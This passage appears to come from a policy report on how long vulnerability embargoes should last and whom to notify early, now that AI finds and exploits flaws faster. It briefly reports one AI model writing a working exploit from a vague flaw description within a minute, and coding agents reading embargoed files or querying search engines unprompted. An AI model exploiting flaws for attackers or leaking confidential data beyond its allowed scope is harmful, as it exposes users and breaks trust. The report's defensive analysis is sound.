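Simple arithmetic shows how much a higher rate would matter. If others find a flaw at a constant rate *r*, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is:

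chance = 1 − exp(−*rT*)

In the first scenario, others find 5.7 per cent of flaws within a year, a low rate for the period before capable AI. In the second, they find a third within 90 days. Both rates are assumptions. The one-third figure is based on Bagnall's estimate, but Bagnall gave no time window, and some of the duplicates may have arrived after 90 days.

| Length of secrecy | Others find 5.7% in a year | Others find a third in 90 days |
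|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 14 days | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 33.3% |

Shortening an embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents about 21 rediscoveries per 100 flaws at the high rate, but only about one at the low rate, where the change hardly matters.

However, only hostile rediscovery does harm. Honest finders send duplicate reports but criminals stay quiet, so maintainers can count only the harmless cases. If one rediscovery in ten is hostile, the high rate gives attackers a 4.0 per cent chance of finding the flaw within 90 days and a 1.3 per cent chance within 30. A 30-day limit would then prevent attackers from finding about 2.7 flaws in every 100 during the embargo. The actual benefit would be smaller, because vendors release many fixes before day 90, which ends the secrecy early.

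The drawback is that finders would publish more flaws before anyone has a fix. With a 90-day limit and a grace period, Google published about 3 per cent of the flaws it found before they were fixed. If secret and public exploitation did equal harm, a 30-day limit would be worthwhile in this example only if it raised that share by less than three percentage points. To stay below that, vendors would have to fix flaws far faster than they did in 2026. If most rediscoveries were hostile, a 30-day limit would be worthwhile even if finders published many more flaws unfixed. Nobody has measured what share of rediscoveries are hostile, so this arithmetic can't establish that 30 days is right.

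The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In a proposed addition to the Linux kernel's rules for reporting flaws, Tarreau (2026) wrote that several researchers tend to find AI-discovered bugs simultaneously, "often on the same day". This is plausible if many people run a new model on the same code as soon as the model is released. Much of the danger would then fall in the first few days, before even a 30-day limit could help. A flaw that nobody else has found after a month may be harder to find, so the remaining 60 days may be less risky than the table implies, though the next model release could suddenly raise the risk.

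### How quickly publication leads to an attack

In an explanation last updated in July 2025, Google argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws without Google's help. The argument depends on attackers needing considerable skill and time to turn a description into an exploit, but AI reduces both.

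In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy publicly posted a fix for cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. The flaw let strangers request files outside the folder that a website was meant to share. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website received requests of that type (Willison, 2026). The fix may have prompted them, but automated scanners often try such requests on any website they find, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

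Madhavapeddy's next test is better evidence. He gave AI agents only a vague description of the flaw and asked them to exploit it. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an exploit in under a minute, according to tl;dr sec. Madhavapeddy concluded that a rumour of a flaw may now be enough for attackers, and Schneier (2026) repeated the warning in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. The test covered one flaw of a familiar and fairly simple kind, and a complicated flaw in an operating system might take much longer to exploit. But defenders can't assume they will have days between a fix and the first attack.

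Some attacks begin even earlier. In an interview with Vincent Danen, Red Hat's head of product security, Willing (2026) gives the time to exploitation as "minus seven days" (*Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap*), which means that attackers strike before the event from which defenders start counting. The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited. A longer embargo would not have helped the victims of those early attacks.

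Faster exploitation undermines several existing compromises. Anthropic and Google both wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, but Google acknowledges that attackers study fixes and quickly work out what the vendor has left out. Under a trial policy, Google also announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the vendor and product but not the details, so that companies further down the supply chain can prepare for a fix. Google judged in the past that an attacker would learn nothing useful from this announcement. AI makes that judgement less safe, both for Google's announcements and for advance notices like OpenSSL's.

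### Treat the flaw as public, or release the fixes together?

AI therefore strengthens the case both for ending secrecy early and for preparing everyone before it ends. Open-source maintainers disagreed about this in a discussion that began on 28 April with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, faced a flood of AI-assisted reports. He was tempted to assume that anyone could find the same flaws and to abandon embargoes for them.

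Stanley also feared that AI services would learn about secret flaws from maintainers who used them to write fixes, then reveal those flaws to other users. This danger seems smaller because, as colleagues pointed out to Stanley by the next day, some business contracts rule out such learning and new data takes about six months to enter public models. OpenStack's embargoes last at most 90 days. Rediscovery can happen without such a leak when a second person asks a similar tool a similar question.

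Bachmeyer wanted maintainers to refuse embargoes for flaws found with public AI models. Maintainers can't know who else has used the same tool without telling them, and secrecy delays the fix by limiting who can work on it. Tarreau (2026), who also works on the Linux kernel, had already changed his own practice. He removes unnecessary details from the public description of a change, adds the fix and releases it. He does this because he thinks an embargo leaves users exposed to anybody lucky enough to find the same problem.

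The kernel's developers soon made this a rule. In a message that Peisach (2026) quotes in *Documentation*, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed on 6 May that security bugs found by AI should simply be public. Tarreau drafted the wording two days later. Under the guidance, people who use AI to find a kernel bug must treat it as public, but should keep the code that demonstrates it private and offer it to maintainers on request. The guidance became part of Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle pointed out that the maintainers of several programs that run the internet's address system also seemed to agree with Stanley. Withholding the demonstration code will at least deter people without a capable model, but Madhavapeddy's test suggests that it won't stop an attacker who has one.

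Bagnall gave the best reason to keep coordinating. If AI can build an exploit from a fix or an announcement, users of every affected product are in danger once the first supplier publishes, so releasing fixes together matters more than before. If Ferry's volunteers had published their fix alone on day 20, anyone with a model could have used it to attack the hospital, which had to wait for the archive company's fix. Tarreau's method works well for users who receive kernel updates directly and promptly, but not for those who must wait for another company.

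In 2026, the finders of the Copy Fail flaw in the Linux kernel told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux systems, according to Red Hat's *Beyond automation*. They then published an exploit before the distributors had fixes ready. Two of the finders later discussed their mistakes with Wilson (2026) in *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*. Days after the exploit came out, somebody leaked details of another kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, and its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had to disclose it before anyone could develop patches. Leaving distributors out did harm in the Copy Fail case, but including them requires secrecy that can easily fail, as it did with Dirty Frag.

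Red Hat, which distributes Linux to businesses, has defended coordination. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process built on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article with the same title, explains that experts still have to confirm findings, judge their effects and write reliable fixes, and that operators need time to protect their users. This is true, but it doesn't answer Bachmeyer, because attackers won't wait for the experts to finish. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in early notice. Its engineers see both sides, since Lang, who reported the duplicates, works there. The company also accepts limits on secrecy, and under its *Security embargoes*, a leak leads to immediate publication.

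ROI AI raised a different objection after OpenStack made one of the company's reports public. It said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known the report would be published. ROI AI was promoting its own services, but other finders may feel the same way. If maintainers publish reports as soon as they arrive, some finders will stop sending them, and the maintainers will learn of those flaws later or from an attack.

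### The cost to maintainers

Many maintainers object to the labour that secrecy requires more than to secrecy itself. Stanley wrote that his team's private procedures were "bursting at the seams", and that the pressure caused accidents that broke embargoes before distributors had enough warning. Publishing reports immediately would let more volunteers help. An embargo that overworked people can't keep may be worse than none, because the parties rely on it when they plan.

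With shorter limits, fewer cases stay private at any one time, but maintainers must deal with each one sooner. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), which launched a programme to help open-source projects, OpenAI acknowledged that maintainers were sorting through more reports with the same time and resources. Anthropic promises to include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where possible, and to agree a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. That promise matters more to three volunteers than the choice between 30 and 45 days, because twenty reports in one morning would be too many to handle within either limit.

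### Choosing a date for each flaw

The evidence supports 30 days as a starting point for serious flaws that AI helped to find, but not as a rule for every product. Maintainers who can fix a flaw in a few days and deliver the update automatically have little reason to keep it secret for a month. Bagnall contrasts OpenStack, where some engineers seem to plan upgrades full-time, with curl, a small download program that updates automatically on their workstations. A single limit would be too long for curl or too short for many OpenStack operators.

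The effort behind the discovery should also affect the disclosure date. If a widely available model found the flaw in an afternoon, the parties should plan for an embargo of days. If specialists spent weeks on it with a model that few people can use, a longer embargo is more defensible until a comparable model becomes widely available. A duplicate report during the embargo is stronger evidence that others can find the flaw than any estimate. ROI AI considered duplicates a reason to give a flaw priority, and Bachmeyer considered them a reason to end the embargo as well. Both responses make sense if a fix is nearly ready. If it isn't, the parties should at least shorten the embargo and prepare advice that operators can use without a fix.

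OpenAI's framework of October 2026 takes a similar approach. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the framework leaves open how long disclosure windows should run. It does list events that should make the parties reconsider the date: an attack, a leak, a public patch that reveals the flaw, or a stalled repair that increases the danger. A duplicate report should be on that list too. But without a fixed limit, a vendor making slow progress could keep its users waiting indefinitely, so the parties need both a deadline and a list of events that can shorten it.

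Starting work on a fix sooner can save as much time as changing the deadline. The archive company in Ferry's case learned of the flaw on day 9 and had a fix 26 days later. If it had learned of the flaw on day 0 and worked at the same speed, both suppliers could have released their fixes on day 26, within Anthropic's new limit and a week before the attack on the hospital.

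## Who should be told before the public, and should governments be among them?

Telling the archive company on day 0 would have meant sharing the secret with one more organisation for nine more days. Early notice, which means telling selected organisations about a vulnerability before the public, always gives some users a head start but puts everyone else at slightly greater risk.

Several kinds of company can use early notice of a vulnerability. Operating system distributors must adapt the fix to each version they support and test it. Hosting companies may have to restart thousands of machines. Firewall makers can write rules that block attacks before they reach vulnerable machines, which protects even customers who are slow to install the fix.

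### How quickly the risk grows

Suppose a maintainer tells *n* recipients, and each has the same chance *p* of leaking the secret before the release. The chance that all of them keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Recipients | Each leaks with chance 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

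Fifty recipients who are each 99 per cent reliable will therefore leak about two secrets in five.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, so a leak by one recipient doesn't change the chance of a leak by another. But recipients often rent servers from the same cloud company or fall under the same law. If all fifty could leak only through one cloud company, and that company had a 1 per cent chance of a breach, the chance of a leak would be 1 per cent instead of 39.5 per cent. However, that breach could expose every other secret the recipients had stored there.

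The formula also assumes that all recipients are equally likely to leak. Suppose 49 recipients each have a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking and the fiftieth has a 25.5 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them leaks is 41.7 per cent. Removing the unreliable recipient lowers that chance to 21.8 per cent, while removing any other recipient instead hardly changes it. A maintainer who wants a safer list should therefore look for the few members most likely to leak before trying to shorten the whole list.

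Ferry has 4,000 users, so telling a recipient with a 1 per cent chance of leaking puts 40 organisations at risk on average. Telling it does more good than harm if it can use the notice to protect more than 40, assuming that all organisations would suffer equally and nobody else leaks first. The archive company passes this rough test if it has a few hundred customers. The hospital can protect only itself, so it fails unless the volunteers consider protecting a hospital far more important than protecting an average user.

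### Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017, the computer industry had to decide whom to tell about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. They let one program read data belonging to another, and fixing them required changes to operating systems, cloud services and the processors' built-in software. Google Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Over the following months, the group grew to include Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and some Linux distributors. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes in the public Linux code and worked out much about the flaws, so the companies published on 3 January instead.

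Many organisations that needed early notice, including smaller cloud hosts and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws when the public did. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, later complained that Intel had not let engineers at different Linux distributors talk to one another. US-CERT, then the US government's civilian response team, also received no early notice. But Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that January.

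Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven companies on 24 January. They asked why the companies had imposed an embargo, when they had told US-CERT and CERT/CC, and whether they had considered the effects on critical infrastructure and on companies outside the group. Intel replied that it had seen no sign of attacks and so had not told the government before publication. At a hearing in July, senators asked why Chinese companies had known first.

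Intel's reply made some sense, because US-CERT could not have repaired a processor. But the agency could have helped power companies and hospitals prepare for fixes that slowed some machines down. Leaving out the US government also did not ensure that the flaws stayed secret from other governments, because another government could compel cooperation from companies Intel had informed.

### The Linux kernel's memorandum

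The kernel's developers now have written rules for flaws of this kind. Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* explains that the hardware security team is not a formal body and cannot sign confidentiality agreements, so it offers a memorandum of understanding instead. Individual developers may be bound by their employers' agreements, but they cannot sign their own as kernel developers.

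A company that reports a processor flaw gets an encrypted mailing list for that case only. The security team suggests which experts to inform first, after those experts have promised to follow the memorandum. The company should list everyone else who knows about the flaw or should be told, so that engineers at different companies can find and consult one another. Intel prevented this in 2017 by keeping the distributors separate.

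The experts can bring in more developers during the work. If a new developer's employer is not on the company's list, the company has five working days to object. If it does not reply in that time, the developer can join, so a slow reply cannot hold up the fix indefinitely. Participants may not discuss the flaw outside the list or use shared resources, such as their employer's build machines, where colleagues might see the code.

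Anyone who breaks the promise loses access immediately to the case and to future ones, and the team informs the other parties. The Linux kernel documentation calls this "a highly effective deterrent in our community". That is plausible for people whose careers depend on working on the kernel.

The kernel team does not give anyone early notice simply for being a user or distributor. When the embargo ends, it publishes the fixes to everyone at the same time. This means that few more people than are needed to write the fix learn of the flaw early, but every cloud host has to start work on the same day that attackers can.

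### What Xen's members may do before release

Xen is a hypervisor, a program that lets one physical computer run many separate virtual machines. Cloud companies use it to rent parts of one computer to different customers, so a serious flaw could let one customer read another's data. According to eWeek's *How Xen Manages Security Disclosure*, the usual advice is to tell as few organisations as possible about a flaw before the public, but Xen has opened its early-notice list to about 75. If each organisation independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking any given flaw, slightly more than half of the flaws would leak.

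The criteria for early notice in Xen Project's *Security policy* favour organisations that can protect others. Public hosting companies, sellers of Xen-based systems and distributors can qualify if they offer a genuine service. An organisation that uses Xen only for its own systems needs about 300,000 virtual machines. A volunteer project with two or three regular developers is very likely to qualify, while one person working a few hours a month probably won't. Applicants write to a public mailing list and must show they have their own channel for receiving security reports. The team is not allowed to accept incomplete applications.

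Members usually receive the advisory and fixes two working weeks before publication. Until then, they may tell their users only that an issue exists, what its Xen reference number is and when publication is planned. They may not reveal what the flaw does or which systems it affects, or distribute repaired software, even without its source code. Participants in a 2012 debate, *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, had warned that people can often discover a flaw by reverse-engineering the repaired program.

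Hosts may, however, install the fix on their own machines during the embargo if the Xen team permits it. The team normally does, even where outsiders manage or use the guest virtual machines. It refuses only when the repaired system would behave differently enough to reveal the flaw. Permission used to be unclear, but each Xen Project advisory now includes a standard section on deployment. A host can also tell its customers that it is restarting their servers for security reasons. Early installation is the most useful feature of the list, because it protects some customers before the public knows about the flaw.

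It also makes membership commercially valuable. In September 2014, a Xen flaw known as XSA-108 attracted wide press coverage while still under embargo. Between 26 September and 1 October, the project added 27 organisations to the list, most of them hosting companies. According to Xen Project's *Security policy ambiguities* (2014), the team had to formalise its handling of applications hastily and faced difficult questions about its own rules. Members wanted to know whether they could share fixes with one another, install them early and warn customers, and the project later consulted on these questions. Hosting companies had good reason to apply then, but each late addition increased the risk of a leak when the least time remained to benefit from the notice. A standing agreement would do better to admit members between emergencies and close the list during an embargo, except to organisations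 that are essential for a fix to work.

The project also removed Intel from the list after a membership review in 2015, and Google in 2018. When an embargo ends, the team discloses any controversial decisions it had to make in private, so outsiders can then judge whether it treated non-members fairly.

### Microsoft's program and the suspected leaks

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives technical details of vulnerabilities, and sometimes demonstration exploits, to companies that defend its customers before it releases its monthly security updates. Members use this information to write rules for firewalls and antivirus products. They must sign a confidentiality agreement, build such protections themselves and not make attack tools. Thirty days after each release, they must report on the protections they built, so Microsoft can see who uses the information.

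Confidentiality agreements have not prevented every leak. In 2012, Microsoft removed a Chinese member of its program, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching one (Wee, *MAPP Update*, 2012). Microsoft reportedly also suspected that another Chinese group had used the program to learn of flaws in Exchange, its email server. Attackers used those flaws against tens of thousands of organisations in 2021. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, recounts both cases.

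The third suspected leak involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July 2025, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. ProPublica reported that the fix came out on 8 July and that attackers soon found a way around it. According to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro suspected a leak from the program.

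The timing suggests a leak but proves little. The three notices went out 14 days, five days and one day before the release, which matches the program's normal schedule. If a member that heard only on 7 July was the source, it would have had to pass on the details, and someone would have had to build an attack, within the same day. A member with longer notice is a more likely source. But someone had discovered the flaw in May, before the program's members were told, and attackers may have found it independently. Microsoft would have had reason to restrict access even if it only suspected a leak, so FDD goes too far when it writes that the company's response appears to confirm that Beijing passes the program's information to its hackers. Microsoft declined to discuss its investigation, and Beijing denied involvement.

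The program's history can also be used to check the assumed 1 per cent chance of a leak. The program was 17 years old in 2025 and had around 100 partners, at least 19 of them Chinese, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). With a release each month and 100 partners throughout, partners would have had about 20,000 occasions to leak, and a 1 per cent chance each time would have produced about 200 leaks. One confirmed breach and two suspected ones suggest a chance closer to one in 7,000. The true figure is probably higher, because a partner that helps an intelligence service would try to hide it, but 1 per cent may be too pessimistic for companies that stand to lose their access.

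Microsoft responded by limiting what some members receive. A spokesperson told Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) that the limits apply in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to their governments. The company did not expel Chinese members altogether, despite FDD's title, and its partner list still includes Alibaba and Baidu. The program now has these levels:

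| Level | Notice before the monthly update | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, without demonstration exploits | Companies with a legal duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies without such a duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members who share data on threats |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted members who test Microsoft's guidance |

Microsoft previously gave every new member 24 hours' notice. If a member is equally likely to leak in any hour, reducing its notice from 14 days to six hours cuts the risk to one fifty-sixth. Six hours may still be enough to write a simple blocking rule, though not to test it well. A limit based on legal duties is also easier to defend than one based on nationality. Members must disclose any obligation to report flaws to others, which Xen does not ask its applicants about.

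### What governments do with a secret flaw

FDD notes that the SharePoint attackers broke into at least half a dozen US government agencies. Governments therefore need fixes as much as anyone, and they can warn organisations that a maintainer has never heard of. But governments also run intelligence services that break into foreign computers and can use unpatched flaws to do so. A company that reports a flaw to a government cannot easily know whether the government's defenders or its attackers will act first.

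The United States settles this conflict through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. A board drawn from several departments then weighs each flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against how many people use the product and how much harm attackers could do. It also considers the consequences for American companies and for relations with other countries. The board can have the government tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret. If the flaw stays secret, the board reconsiders the decision each year.

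Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the process as transparent by design and generally favourable to disclosure. The public can read the criteria but can't check how the board applied them to a particular flaw. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can also restrict what the United States discloses. A company that gives CISA early notice should therefore ask in writing whether its report could enter this process.

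Under rules that three Chinese authorities published in July 2021, companies doing business in China must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before the vendor has had a reasonable chance to fix the flaw, unless the ministry agrees. They may not tell anyone overseas except the vendor, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, confirms that the 48-hour rule still applies.

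The duty extends beyond a company's own products. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of the system for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, cites the case of Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators suspended from a partnership because it had not reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program that it did not make. According to the study, the ministry must share the reports it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access to its own database. These partners include a military contractor linked to the theft of data from the US insurer Anthem, and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

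There are several pieces of evidence that Chinese intelligence uses reported flaws:

- In 2017, Recorded Future's statistical analysis indicated that a database run by the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them. After the findings came out, the ministry removed the database's historical figures.
- The ministry requires 151 companies that support this database to supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year between them, at least 141 of them critical.
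- Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the 2021 rules a likely cause. It had less than a year of data.
- A public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems went from a few hundred entries a year between 2018 and 2020 to ten in 2022.

The 2017 analysis is the strongest evidence, but it concerns an older, voluntary channel. The fall in published industrial flaws could mean that the ministry is not telling vendors about them, as Cary and Del Rosso suggest, or that the database publishes flaws only once fixes are available. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it submitted its own flaws but received no reports of flaws others had found in its products. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted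 to the government. None of this evidence traces a flaw from a report under the 2021 rules to an attack, but it does show that the intelligence service has access to reported flaws and has misused such access before.

Early access to a flaw can be enough to put a company under conflicting obligations. Alibaba, Huawei and Qihoo 360 receive details from Xen's early-notice list two weeks before publication. If hearing about a flaw from Xen counts as discovering it, Chinese law requires them to report it within 48 hours, about 12 days before the release, while Xen's rules require them to keep it secret. Qihoo 360's chief executive said in 2017 that vulnerabilities were strategic resources that "should stay in China". Microsoft avoids the legal conflict by giving members only six hours' notice, so they can wait for publication and still meet the 48-hour deadline, although a member that wants to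 report at once can still do so.

FDD wants American companies to exclude Chinese ones entirely. That would remove unusually high-risk recipients, but it could also reduce the number of flaws that defenders hear about. Chinese researchers have been an important source of vulnerability reports worldwide, and an earlier Atlantic Council study found that reports from certain Chinese companies fell sharply after US trade restrictions. Giving Chinese companies shorter notice, without demonstration exploits, provides most of the protection of excluding them and leaves them some reason to keep cooperating.

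### When a government should hear early

The case for telling governments is strongest for flaws in software that essential services use. In Ferry's case, a national response team could find out which hospitals use the medical archive and make sure each has somebody on duty when the fix comes out, which the volunteers could not do themselves. A government may also see signs of attacks that no company sees, and could then warn the parties that their embargo has failed.

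Cary and Del Rosso also note that if China's ministry lets security companies read all the reports it receives, those companies can detect attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. The pair could not establish whether the ministry allows this. Such access would be an advantage over the American system, where a security company usually learns of a flaw from attacks on its customers or from a public notice.

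They still advise the United States against a similar duty, for two reasons. The US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks, and it would have little time to use the information, given a 2018–2019 figure of nine days between report and patch. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Google Project Zero's reports for 2026 show that many fixes take more than a month, so a government would often have weeks to prepare.

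Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, gave The Record a better reason for caution, which is that adversaries will try to steal a government's collection of unpatched flaws. If one country demands reports, others will follow, and the same flaw will end up in many such collections. The leak formula understates this danger, because a government can use a flaw for espionage without leaking it. The European Union's new reporting duty is narrower than China's and covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

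The parties should tell national response teams immediately when attackers are using a flaw. Before an attack, they should tell a team only if it can use the time, for example to prepare hospitals for an update. A team can do that with the product's name, the likely harm and the release date, so it seldom needs the demonstration exploit. A few days' notice is usually enough. The team should promise in writing to use the information only for defence and not to pass it to intelligence agencies. If its country's law prevents this, it should be told only a few hours before the public, like entry-level members of Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing programme. The same terms should apply to every government, partly because a maintainer with users in thirty countries would otherwise have to decide which governments to trust.

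### Is an AI service another recipient?

Maintainers who don't notify governments may still disclose a whole vulnerability report to an AI company by pasting it into a chatbot for help with the fix. Most early-notice rules don't mention AI services, but their existing wording fairly clearly rules this out. Kernel developers may not put embargoed work on their own employer's build machines, and an outside AI company is further removed than their employer. Xen requires technical measures to keep the material from organisations that are not on its early-notice list. Amazon is on the list and sells access to AI models, but Xen permits sharing only with members' security teams, not with every service a member runs.

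Pasting the report into a hosted model therefore counts as telling another party, even if no one there reads it. The risk depends on what happens to the text. Jeremy Stanley's colleagues on the oss-security mailing list argued that an embargo will usually end before a model could learn the secret and repeat it to other users. One of them, Greg Dahlman, still refuses to put client data on shared services and advised people to assume that anyone who receives a secret might leak it. A provider may also store the text for months, and its staff may read it if an automatic filter mistakes a maintainer's exploit code for an attack.

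Dahlman considered AI tools that act on a user's computer a greater risk. According to a description he quoted of Cursor, a programming assistant, its agent could by design read files without asking, except those the user had listed as off limits. A maintainer might open such a tool for unrelated work and let it read the embargoed report in the next folder. An agent that can search the web might also enter the name of the vulnerable function into a search engine, revealing it to the search provider without anyone having chosen to.

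AI services also weaken the assumption of independence. If thirty of fifty recipients use the same provider, a single breach there could expose all thirty copies of the secret, along with the secrets of every other embargo those recipients have joined. The provider's location matters, as a member's does, because its government may be able to demand the text.

A complete ban could leave users exposed for longer, because Ferry's volunteers may need AI to write a fix within 30 days. If they have a powerful enough computer, they can avoid telling anyone by running an open-weight model on it offline. Otherwise the parties can approve a particular service by name, provided that it does not train on the text, deletes it promptly and gives the model no access to the web or to other files. The risk is smallest when the provider's own staff found the flaw, since the company already has the report.

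## What did joint responses to earlier internet emergencies achieve?

In 2008, a coordinator contacted roughly 150 suppliers about a secret flaw in the internet's address system, and no details became public until after the fix was out. If each supplier had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would have been 78 per cent. Responses to the Conficker worm, the Heartbleed flaw and the Log4Shell flaw were much less orderly. None of these four emergencies involved AI, but responders faced many of the problems that an agreement on AI-enabled attacks has to solve.

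### The DNS flaw of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to make DNS servers accept forged answers, which could send someone who typed a bank's domain name to a criminal's copy of the site. Products from many companies shared the weakness because it was in the design of DNS.

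On 31 March, representatives of 16 vendors met at Microsoft's campus in Redmond. The organisers were so secretive that some people flew in without knowing what the flaw was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. CERT/CC then looked for other makers of DNS software in two rounds. Its first message only asked who had written their own DNS software, and its second gave the technical details and the timetable. This two-step approach is worth copying because suppliers whose products are unaffected never need to learn the details of the flaw.

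The group chose a fix that would hide the flaw. A DNS server accepts an answer only if it carries the same number as the question, and there are 65,536 possible numbers. Many servers also sent every question from the same port, a numbered channel on the computer, so a forger had only that number to guess. After the fix, servers also picked the port at random from about 16,000, which left the forger with about a billion combinations. This made all forgeries harder, so the change did not reveal Kaminsky's method. The vendors released their fixes together on 8 July, so that one vendor's early fix would not expose another's customers.

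Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw a month later at the Black Hat security conference and asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. Some doubted that he had found anything new, so he told a few of them the details to win them over. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a researcher outside the group, published a guess. Matasano, a security company that knew the details, confirmed it on its blog, eWeek reported. Matasano soon withdrew the post, but by 23 July a working exploit was available in Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing attacks, according to Bitdefender's *On The Cost of 5 Minutes Of Fame*.

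How the secret leaked matters to anyone writing an agreement, although Schneier's *The DNS Vulnerability* argued that the manner of the leak was unimportant and that too many people knew the secret for it to last. The vendors kept quiet for 99 days after the meeting, and the confirmation came from a company that had no fix to write. According to Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, another researcher, Pieter de Boer, found the flaw independently only 51 hours after the July announcement. Withholding the details after the release may therefore have delayed a skilled attacker by as little as two days.

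An agreement based on this case would set one date for releasing the fix and another for publishing the details. It would also bind anyone the parties brief to gain support, and require everyone it covers not to comment if an outsider correctly guesses the details. The simultaneous release was incomplete, because some makers of DNS client software had not announced fixes by 8 July, according to a CNET report cited in *Dan Kaminsky Breaks DNS* (2008). CERT/CC had at least told national response teams abroad, so customers of those companies could ask those teams for help.

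### Conficker: blocking addresses without a contract

Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008, and four weeks later the Conficker worm began using that flaw to infect millions of computers whose owners had not installed the update. The danger was that the worm's unknown author would use them all to attack something at once.

Each infected computer calculated a new list of 250 web addresses every day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author only had to register one address and put instructions there. Researchers took the worm's code apart, calculated the same lists in advance and began registering the addresses first.

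Early volunteers themselves paid for the internet addresses that the Conficker worm would try, and registered them by hand. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked for help from Neustar, the company that managed registrations for addresses ending in .biz. Neustar asked ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, to waive its fees, and ICANN agreed to such a request for the first time. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had secured every address that the worm would try over the next ten days. These details come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 participants.

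The group's members signed no contract, and about a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus, led at first by T.J. Campana of Microsoft and later by Rodney Joffe of Neustar. One participant recalled that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". This arrangement kept competitors working together but made it hard to hold anyone responsible for mistakes. In March the group missed two or three addresses (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and nearly a million computers moved to a new version of the worm.

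From 1 April, the new version would generate 50,000 addresses a day under 116 endings, 110 of which belonged to countries and territories. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block them, and it had never dealt with many of these registries. ICANN helped to send each one a briefing on the threat and the steps to take. Most agreed. A few replied that blocking the addresses would break their countries' rules, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The group still blocked all the addresses on 1 April, according to the Rendon Group.

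Missing a single address would have mattered less by then, because each computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses. If the computers chose at random, one missed address would have reached about 1 per cent of them in a day, and 50 missed addresses about 40 per cent. Computers with the older version tried all 250 addresses, so one missed address could have reached every one that was online.

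The new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which no registry could block. On 8 April the author used this route to install software for sending spam and selling fake antivirus products. Participants still considered the effort a success because no large attack followed. They may be right, but the author may have lost interest, been scared off by the publicity or never planned such an attack.

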